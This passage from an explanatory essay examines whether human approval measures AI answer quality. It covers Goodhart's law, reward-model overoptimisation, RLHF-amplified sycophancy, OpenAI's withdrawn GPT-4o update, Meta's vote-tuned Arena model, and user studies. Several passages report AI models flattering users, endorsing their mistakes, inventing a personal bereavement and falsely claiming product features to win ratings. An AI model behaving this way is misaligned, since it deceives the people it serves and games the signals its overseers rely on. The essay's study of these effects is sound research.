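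The researchers do offer some evidence of real differences between users. They used the topics and style of people's requests to predict individual Elo ratings, with 35% less error than if they assumed that everyone matched the average. For Bradley-Terry ratings, the reduction was 12%. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design based on how well it performed on those same 18, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy.

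Users also asked for different things. One concentrated on history and government, while another asked about more than 20 topics. Two people with identical standards could rank the models differently if one wanted help with history and the other with fiction.

### Choosing the voters

Anyone who holds the construct view therefore has to specify whose approval counts. For the prompted models, the claim that "the AI writes better prose" was true if judged by general readers' approval but false if judged by trained writers'. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the same side, though by different margins.

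A leaderboard's choice of voters determines whose approval counts, whether or not its designers intended this, and no particular choice follows from the idea that preference is quality. Arena counts visitors to its site who choose to vote, and in an ordinary pooled ranking someone who votes 300 times has 300 times the influence of someone who votes once. Prolific's study counts participants in the UK and US. Hume would have counted only practised and unprejudiced judges.

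The purpose of a test can sometimes determine whose approval should count. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI imitations could take sales from living authors, and for that question book buyers' approval matters more than writing teachers'. A literary magazine choosing pieces for its next issue might reasonably give the teachers more weight. But the preferences of raters chosen to predict sales are evidence about sales, and calling them "writing quality" obscures why those raters were chosen.

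Narrower groups have less internal disagreement, but if each group is a single person, that person becomes the only authority on what is good for them. Their vote could then be wrong only if they would vote differently under better conditions. Gârbacea and colleagues propose a middle course, with separate rankings for different kinds of user, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. Each group would need to be large enough for stable scores, and its members similar enough for the average to describe them. Trained writers may be such a group for literary prose, but general readers probably aren't, because their agreement is low (a kappa of about 0.1).

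## Whether approval stays a good guide once models are trained to win it

Even with the right voters, a tester has to consider that the models may have been trained extensively to win their votes. Before such training, a condolence that asked about the woman's father probably showed that its writer had read her message closely. Once developers reward whatever wins votes, a model can learn to ask about the dead person in every condolence, so the question no longer shows that the message was read closely.

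The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any misused target, so *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways a measure can fail. The examples in the last column apply these types to the condolence.

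| Type | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects whatever else raised them, including luck | The top-scoring condolence is good, but not as good as its score |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal stop moving together at extreme values | Some reassurance comforts the woman, but two pages of it don't |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure, or something linked to it, without changing the goal | Attentive writers tend to write more, so a developer makes replies longer, but they are no more attentive |
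| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal exploits the measure | A company tunes a special version of its model to climb a leaderboard |

### A worked case

Suppose approval is the sum of merit and unrelated appeal, such as a pleasant rhythm. Merit and appeal are independent and normally distributed, and we measure each from its average. If a reply has approval *m*, then

expected merit = *m* × (variance of merit) / (variance of merit + variance of appeal).

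With standard deviations of 1 for merit and 0.5 for appeal, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A reply 2 points above average in approval is therefore, on average, 1.6 points above average in merit.

Now suppose that developers copy each other's methods and the worst models disappear, so the standard deviation of merit falls to 0.5 while appeal varies as much as before. The fraction falls to 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. On average, half of any lead in approval now comes from appeal, even though raters are as careful as before.

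| | Before convergence | After convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an approval lead that is merit, on average | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the more approved of two replies has more merit | 85% | 75% |
| Average approval of the most approved of 100 replies | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Average merit of that reply | 2.2 | 0.9 |

More approval still means more expected merit in both columns, which is a reason to discount votes rather than ignore them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, suggests that regressional failures are the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the right discount. But a tester can't choose between multiplying by 0.8 and by 0.5 without knowing how much merit varies, and the votes give only the variance of the total.

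The worked case is also mild because it assumes normal distributions, in which extreme appeal is very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a much thicker tail than the goal, the result can reverse, so that among the highest scores more approval goes with less merit. The model that claimed to have lost its own father might be an example, since a lie can please a mourner far more than any honest sentence could.

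### If appeal is part of merit

All of these losses depend on counting appeal as something other than merit. Let *k* be the share of appeal that belongs to quality, much like the *k* for length earlier. The fraction becomes

(variance of merit + *k* × variance of appeal) / (variance of merit + variance of appeal).

On the confound view *k* is 0, and the fractions are 0.8 and 0.5. On the construct view *k* is 1, the fraction is 1 in both cases, and the loss vanishes. A model that has learned a pleasant rhythm has simply become better at condolences. (With *k* at 0.5, the fractions are 0.9 and 0.75.)

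Goodhart's law still applies to the construct view. A person's preference can differ from the vote they cast when rushed. A reward model trained on the votes will copy them imperfectly, and the raters may differ from the mourners whose reactions matter. Training can exploit each of these gaps even if quality is nothing more than approval by the right people in the right conditions.

Another difficulty for the conditional view is that training can undermine the conditions it depends on. Thirty seconds per reply may be enough for a rater to judge between two replies by people who weren't thinking about raters, but not between replies from a model trained through thousands of rounds of selection by similar raters.

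### The reward model and its source

The standard experiment on this problem used models that are now long out of date, but researchers still rely on its results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers optimise a model more and more strongly to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

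They then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the score from the large one, which they called the "gold" standard. One method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score at first rose and later fell, roughly following

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels delayed or reduced the fall.

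The worked case can't explain the fall, because higher approval never lowers expected merit there. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type. For example, longer answers may always have been better in a reward model's training pairs, so the model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Collecting fresh labels during training should reduce this problem, but by their formula it doesn't reduce the regressional part.

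However, the gold standard was itself a preference model. The experiment measured how far a smaller model's scores depart from those of the preference model it imitates when developers optimise for the smaller model's scores. It did not measure how far human approval departs from quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of labellers who pick an answer that only appears to match what they want. All three positions can accept the result, because even someone who equates quality with human approval has no reason to equate it with a small model's prediction of that approval.

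### How a slight lean towards agreement grows

To study when approval departs from merit, researchers need to know which replies are good. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use questions in which the user states a false belief, so a reply that agrees is wrong. They ask when preference training makes such agreement more common.

Suppose that a model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before preference training, and that a reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.405 above every correcting one. That is the gap implied by a 60% vote. In the idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the odds of agreement are multiplied by

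e^(0.405β) = 1.5^β,

where β is the pressure towards high scores. At β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 27%. At β = 5 it reaches 65%, and at β = 10 it reaches 94%. Six raters in ten can thus produce a model that agrees nearly every time.

Real replies get more than two different scores. In general, sycophancy grows if the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. Under light pressure, this reduces to comparing average rewards. A majority for agreement in most pairs isn't enough, because a few replies that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences. For example, across ten pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, 60% of raters might choose the agreeing reply in nine pairs but only 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is then (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model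 agree less.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the top-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions but reduced it on the rest, which were the majority, so selecting replies by reward-model score isn't harmful in itself.

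One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief, which requires someone to label the belief as false. But if a woman whose brother hasn't called says he never cared about their father, nobody outside the family can label that belief as true or false.

They conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the message also votes on the replies, because that person shares any misconception in it. If they are right, the recipient is not always the best judge. The bereaved woman may be the only person who can say whether a reply comforted her, but she may still be a poor judge of whether it was right to blame her brother.

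### Do people really vote for flattery?

Training can amplify a preference for validating replies only if human votes already show one, and that preference seems to be small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for it in three public collections of preference comparisons. They had a language model grade how far each reply validated the user's claim, then recorded how often the more validating reply was preferred.

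| Collection | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Less validating | Share preferring the more validating reply, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (public voters) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this lean toward validation is harmless, because the user was often right. For valid factual claims, preferred replies in the Chatbot Arena votes were more validating by 14.2 percentage points, which is what good raters should produce. The collections differ on claims that deserve correction. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, preferred replies were more validating by 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena votes but less validating by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions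 and the choice of raters matter, and that a Community Alignment rater may see the job as weighing values rather than picking a favourite.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these votes weaken the simple story in which people prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. I'd add that 59% is very close to the 60% in the example above, and strong pressure could turn it into a large effect. But they didn't train a model on the votes, and their 59% combines flattery with warranted agreement, so the figure can't simply go into the formula. Prolific's estimate for flattery was smaller, at 53%.

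Sycophancy can also grow without any human votes, because developers often have a language model grade replies during training, using a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". After training with rubrics that emphasised 20 such values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training with rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, though, and when they picked 20 at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

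### Reward models and matters of style

Reward models can also learn to reward features that their raters barely value. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares people and reward models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36).

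The votes used for training may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, the original raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on those votes can't separate a preference for lists from a preference for the better-organised thinking that often comes with them. In the altered pairs, where the content was meant to stay the same, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People also preferred lists, and the reward models agreed with them more on structure than on any other feature.

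The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The human figures rest on only 100 pairs per feature, but a gap of 25 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who replaces human voters with a chatbot may therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the voters didn't have.

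Reward models don't inevitably rely on style, though. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. As the models grew from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, they got better at spotting answers with deliberate errors but not at predicting subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues explain that the larger models became more neutral about style, while some of the subjective tests reward it.

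On the confound view, the larger models had improved and the tests were biased, whereas on the construct view, the models had become worse at predicting part of what people value.

### The ChatGPT update that tested well

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail which signals had looked good.

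The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, its automated evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it.

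Some employees whose job was to talk with the model and judge how it felt said its behaviour seemed slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' doubts, and it went with the users' approval.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

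The confound view fits this episode well. Approval went up, the model got worse in the company's own judgment, and people who weren't relying on click counts noticed first. But OpenAI also relied on user feedback when it decided to withdraw the update, so some of the evidence that the early approval was misleading came from users who later disapproved. In a shorter account published days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval, but one measured under better conditions.

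The episode shows that a model can pass an approval test and still be one its developer regrets releasing. It doesn't show how much of the fault lay with the thumbs-up button, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and released several changes together, which no outsider could test separately.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

In the same month, Arena published more than 2,000 of its votes in response to complaints about Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The version on Arena's site was not the one Meta had released. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Willison also quotes Meta's launch announcement, in which the company had said that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417.

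The Decoder (2025) reported that Arena then added the released version, which came 32nd. Meta told journalists that it experimented with many variants. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Arena later changed its policy.

The two versions of Maverick were different models, and voters judged both. The drop to 32nd place shows that tuning a model for votes can win a lot of them, and that Meta's announcement gave a misleading impression of the model people could download. People often cite the drop as the amount by which votes had overrated Maverick, but it doesn't show that the experimental version was worse than its score, because nobody measured its merit separately. Arena's later adjustment for tone and emojis did lower that score, but this returns to the old dispute over whether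 such an adjustment removes a bias or part of the quality.

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the Llama 4 release. It argued more broadly that companies gain an unfair advantage when they can try many variants and publish only the best score. Some of that advantage comes from selecting lucky scores, which is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

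Arena disputed much of the analysis and replied that all developers were welcome to submit more models, so one company's heavier use of testing did not mean the others had been treated unfairly. This addresses the complaint about access, though a small laboratory may not have 27 variants to submit. The statistical problem remains, and the remedy is to discard the votes used to choose a variant and score it on new ones.

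New votes remove the effect of luck, but if one of the 27 variants won because voters liked its jokes, it will keep winning for as long as they like them. On the construct view, selecting variants by votes is ordinary product development, with Arena's visitors as the customers, while on the confound view it is a search for whatever fools the voters. The episode looks like the adversarial type of Goodhart's law, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how tests of language models fail, warn against diagnosing a type from symptoms alone. Confirming that type would require evidence of what Meta selected for and how that differed from what voters wanted.

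### Does warmth cost accuracy?

If warmth wins votes, developers will train for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If that is right, approval could be an excellent guide to how comforting a model is and still lead developers to build models that get more facts wrong.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They argue that further training on ordinary ch conversations can make a model less accurate, whatever the tone of those conversations. They collected 15,870 conversations between users and ChatGPT, then trained three small models on the original answers and, separately, on warm rewrites of them. The table shows the change in each model's score, in percentage points,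 on the four tests that they say the earlier study used.

| Test | Llama, original tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, original tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
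| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

The warm versions did no worse overall than the versions without added warmth. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone can cause losses of this kind, and that a comparison with the model before fine-tuning overstates the effect of warmth. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on cold rewrites as a control, and those models kept most or all of their accuracy, which is hard to explain if any further training causes the losses.

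Some of Shi and colleagues' other results are also evidence against the claim in their title. When they instructed GPT-4o mini to be warm, without training it, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%, and its score on school mathematics fell steadily as they asked for more warmth. Training can't have caused either drop. Llama, however, did much better at mathematics with a warm prompt, perhaps because the prompt was also more detailed.

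They also trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. When all the training answers were warm, most scores barely moved, but honesty under pressure fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. When the tone varied with the task, with direct answers to sums and warm ones to distressed users, the honesty scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The experiment also lacked a version with a neutral tone throughout, which is the control that Shi and colleagues say earlier work needed.

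The two papers make it fairly likely that using a warm tone for everything sometimes makes models less accurate, but unlikely that warmth must do so. A developer who wants models to comfort mourners without misleading them would probably do better to vary the tone than to avoid warmth. But the developer couldn't detect a loss of accuracy from votes on condolences alone, because condolences rarely contain factual claims.

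## Whether people benefit from the answers they prefer

Calling an answer helpful is partly a claim that it helps somebody, so a tester can compare how much people like an answer with what happens to them after they read it. Somebody still has to decide which effects are good, but there is no comparable check on the quality of a poem.

Advice about quarrels is a good test case because people want both comfort and help from it. When the bereaved woman complains that her brother hasn't called, a reply that takes her side may please her and make her less likely to call him.

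### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of which the forum had judged against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

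They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their past with a model that either took their side or didn't.

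The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed participants' answers, compared with the disapproving ones. The last two columns are in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Intention to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +62% | −28% | +0.64 | +0.83 |
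| Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | 801 | +43% | −21% | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People rated the replies that made them less willing to apologise or make amends about 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, these replies also raised intention to return by 13%, trust in the model's competence by 6–8% and trust in its integrity by 6–9%.

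The effects were smallest for real quarrels, which matter most. The published figures imply that participants' sense of being in the right rose from about 4.2 to 5.2 out of 7, while their willingness to make amends fell from about 4.9 to 4.4. Even after talking with the agreeable model, the average participant was still slightly more willing than unwilling to make amends.

The experiments also had neither a neutral condition nor a group that got no advice, so nobody can tell how much the agreeable model made people stubborn and how much the critical one made them contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement.

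A warm tone didn't change how right participants felt they were, how willing they were to make amends or how highly they rated the reply. The endorsement raised ratings and changed participants' minds. Participants also gave higher ratings when they thought a person had written the reply, but this belief didn't detectably change how much the reply influenced them.

*Science* published an exchange about the paper in July 2026. In a letter titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) agreed that training on users' preferences will predictably produce sycophancy, but had questions about the method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes two of Meng's points: online commenters and experts may not respond as people do in ordinary life, where people also flatter each other, and a less sycophantic model might seem less empathic and be less pleasant to use.

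In their response, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because people often see AI as neutral. Meng's first point applies more to the 49% figure than to the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply. Meng's second point has better evidence.

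### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. Both had the same instructions about tone, but a second step removed any validation from the neutral AI's replies. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were about equal. Meng was apparently right that removing validation makes a model seem less caring.

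In another study, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and said which they would most like to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They cited useful advice as a reason about as often as people who chose the other two, so they don't seem to have knowingly given up good advice for a more pleasant conversation.

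The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used an AI had 12 conversations with it on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support could do harm. Users of the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than users of the neutral AI did. But they didn't feel more understood by other people or become more open to being wrong, both of which usually happen when a person offers such support. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others.

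The 0.19-point difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. Since the comparison is with a neutral AI, it doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied without any AI. Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives, while the gap for the sycophantic AI was only 0.13. Friends may have seemed less satisfying because users felt nearly as understood by the sycophantic AI, and talking to it took less effort.

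*Tailored to you* (2026) also found that after a week of asking models for advice, participants were about 0.6 standard deviations more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert. This comfort isn't a benefit in itself, and it could lead people to ask their friends less often.

In an additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people discussed a conflict in a single conversation with either the sycophantic AI or the neutral one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result makes it more likely that some of the effect they reported in *Science* came from the critical model making people contrite.

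### People who didn't want more agreement

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30. The tasks included choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger, dividing money between a savings account and a fund, and working out somebody's tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

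The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more agreeable version. Participants rated the more agreeable version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be due to chance, but they are good evidence against a strong preference for more agreement in decisions like these. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point".

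The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the decisions to move further apart, as they would if sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. The chatbot also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Its advice leaned towards the user's view but still contained useful facts and counterarguments.

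With the more agreeable version, the two groups moved only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which is indistinguishable from no effect. That version also gave the right answer less often. Participants therefore lost most of the chatbot's influence on their decisions and barely marked it down. (Convergence isn't always a benefit. Two people may have good reasons to give a stranger different amounts.)

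### Different parts of one curve

The three papers compared different levels of sycophancy, which may explain why people seemed to want it in two of them but not in the third.

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Version people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproves of the user's behaviour | Endorses it about as often as leading commercial models | More agreeable |
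| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Gives several perspectives, with validation removed | Actively affirms the user's views | More agreeable |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Agrees about as much as commercial models | Agrees more than any of 102 other models tested | Less agreeable, by a little |

All three results fit a single curve on which approval rises as a model becomes more agreeable, peaks near the level of current models and then falls. Let *x* be the share of a model's arguments that support the user, and suppose the curve is symmetrical around its peak *x**:

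approval = *c* − *k*(*x* − *x**)²,

where *c* is the highest approval and *k* sets how quickly it falls away. If people had liked Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots equally, the peak would lie midway between 0.62 and 0.77, at 0.695. They liked the 0.77 version slightly less, so the peak lies below that, at something under 70% supporting arguments. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew may have been past the peak, since some users turned against it.

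However, each kind of conversation may have its own curve. Somebody who wants a chatbot to check a tax calculation strictly may still want it to take their side against a sister-in-law. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity is involved. An experiment could test for separate curves by giving people several levels of agreement in both kinds of conversation. If approval peaks at a much higher level of agreement for quarrels, developers who follow approval will make models more agreeable about quarrels than they are now.

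The findings about harm are also compatible, because the same model can be worse than a critical adviser and better than no adviser. The results suggest that developers who follow user approval can avoid extreme flattery, at least for practical decisions, but will not make a model more critical than users like.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Someone who holds the construct view can object that the researchers chose the standard. Cheng and colleagues treat an apology as a good outcome and a stronger sense of being right as a bad one. For the imagined quarrels, they relied on Reddit users' verdicts, which are themselves a kind of approval, and nobody established who was in the wrong in the real ones. If an agreeable model persuaded someone to stop apologising to a bullying partner, the researchers would count that as harm.

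Not all users judge sycophancy by the researchers' standard. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern, for example that it could validate harmful thoughts. About 10% were positive, and in some of these, users compared validation to an established psychotherapy technique.

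The objection is weaker against the three-week study, because participants themselves reported lower satisfaction with friends and family. It also doesn't apply to approval based on a mistake. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the agreeable model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment an adviser influenced people more if they thought it was objective. Someone who likes an agreeable model's reply because it seems impartial has been misled, as has a mourner who takes comfort from an AI's story about losing its own father.

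A fairer test is whether the users themselves would still approve of the answers if they knew the effects. The same test appears in informed-preference theories such as Brandt's.

### Telling people about the effects

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

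Participants who saw the warning banner rated the replies 0.14 standard deviations lower for quality than those who saw no banner, and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to return. They felt just as understood, and the banner didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Judging from Cheng and colleagues' confidence intervals, taking the user's side had raised rated quality by roughly a third of a standard deviation in their live chats, so the warning seems to have reversed less than half of that increase.

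Most of the approval remained after the warning, which gives some support to the construct view. But a general warning gives people only limited knowledge. The researchers point out that people often accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. None of the participants learned how the conversation had affected their own judgement, and they gave their ratings before any consequences could follow.

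In ordinary use, some people rate an AI's advice after acting on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average when the AI seemed to risk distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it, but still above average when they had apparently come to believe something false.

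The low ratings from people with regrets are close to true by definition, since somebody who writes "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. People can't withdraw their approval because of a consequence they haven't noticed, just as many lay raters didn't notice when a supportive reply endorsed one side of a family quarrel. (These are voluntary ratings of whole conversations, and a model judged which beliefs were false, so the comparison is a rough one.)

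### Rating an answer after the outcome

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in which the same people rated the same conversation twice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. One version learned from ratings given right after each conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome.

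The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. They decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

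| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

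Before participants knew the outcome, they liked the two assistants about equally, so a preference comparison then would probably have been close to a tie. Yet the first assistant left its customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. It had learned to say that products had features they lacked. Once people knew this, their ratings fell by more than a point.

This result counts against treating an immediate vote as the measure of helpfulness. Because the second rating is also a form of approval, the result best fits the conditional view. However, the researchers assigned the requirements, so participants judged success at a task they had been given rather than one they cared about.

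The method is harder to apply to the woman and her brother. If an agreeable reply persuades her not to ring him, she will never learn how he would have answered. Similarly, people in Liang and colleagues' experiment who bought nothing learned nothing more, even if they had passed up a suitable product. Advice can also change the standard by which someone later judges it. If the reply convinces the woman that her brother never cared, she may be grateful for that reply a year later.

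A tester could get around the first problem by randomly assigning people to different advisers and asking everyone months later how their relationship was going. Comparing the groups would show which advice led to better relationships by people's own account, even though no individual would know what the other advice would have done.

Early approval isn't always misleading. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) tested a chatbot that helped people set goals. The chatbot improved their progress, and they were more willing to recommend it than a control group was to recommend its own activity. The difference in willingness to recommend was 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 two weeks later. If people could judge better after two weeks, the first ratings were in the right direction but overstated the difference.

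### Student ratings and later learning

Universities have collected students' ratings of their teachers for decades, and some can compare them with what students went on to learn. If students didn't choose their first teacher, their performance in the next course in the sequence is a better measure of learning than their grades in the first, which a teacher can raise by drilling them for the exam.

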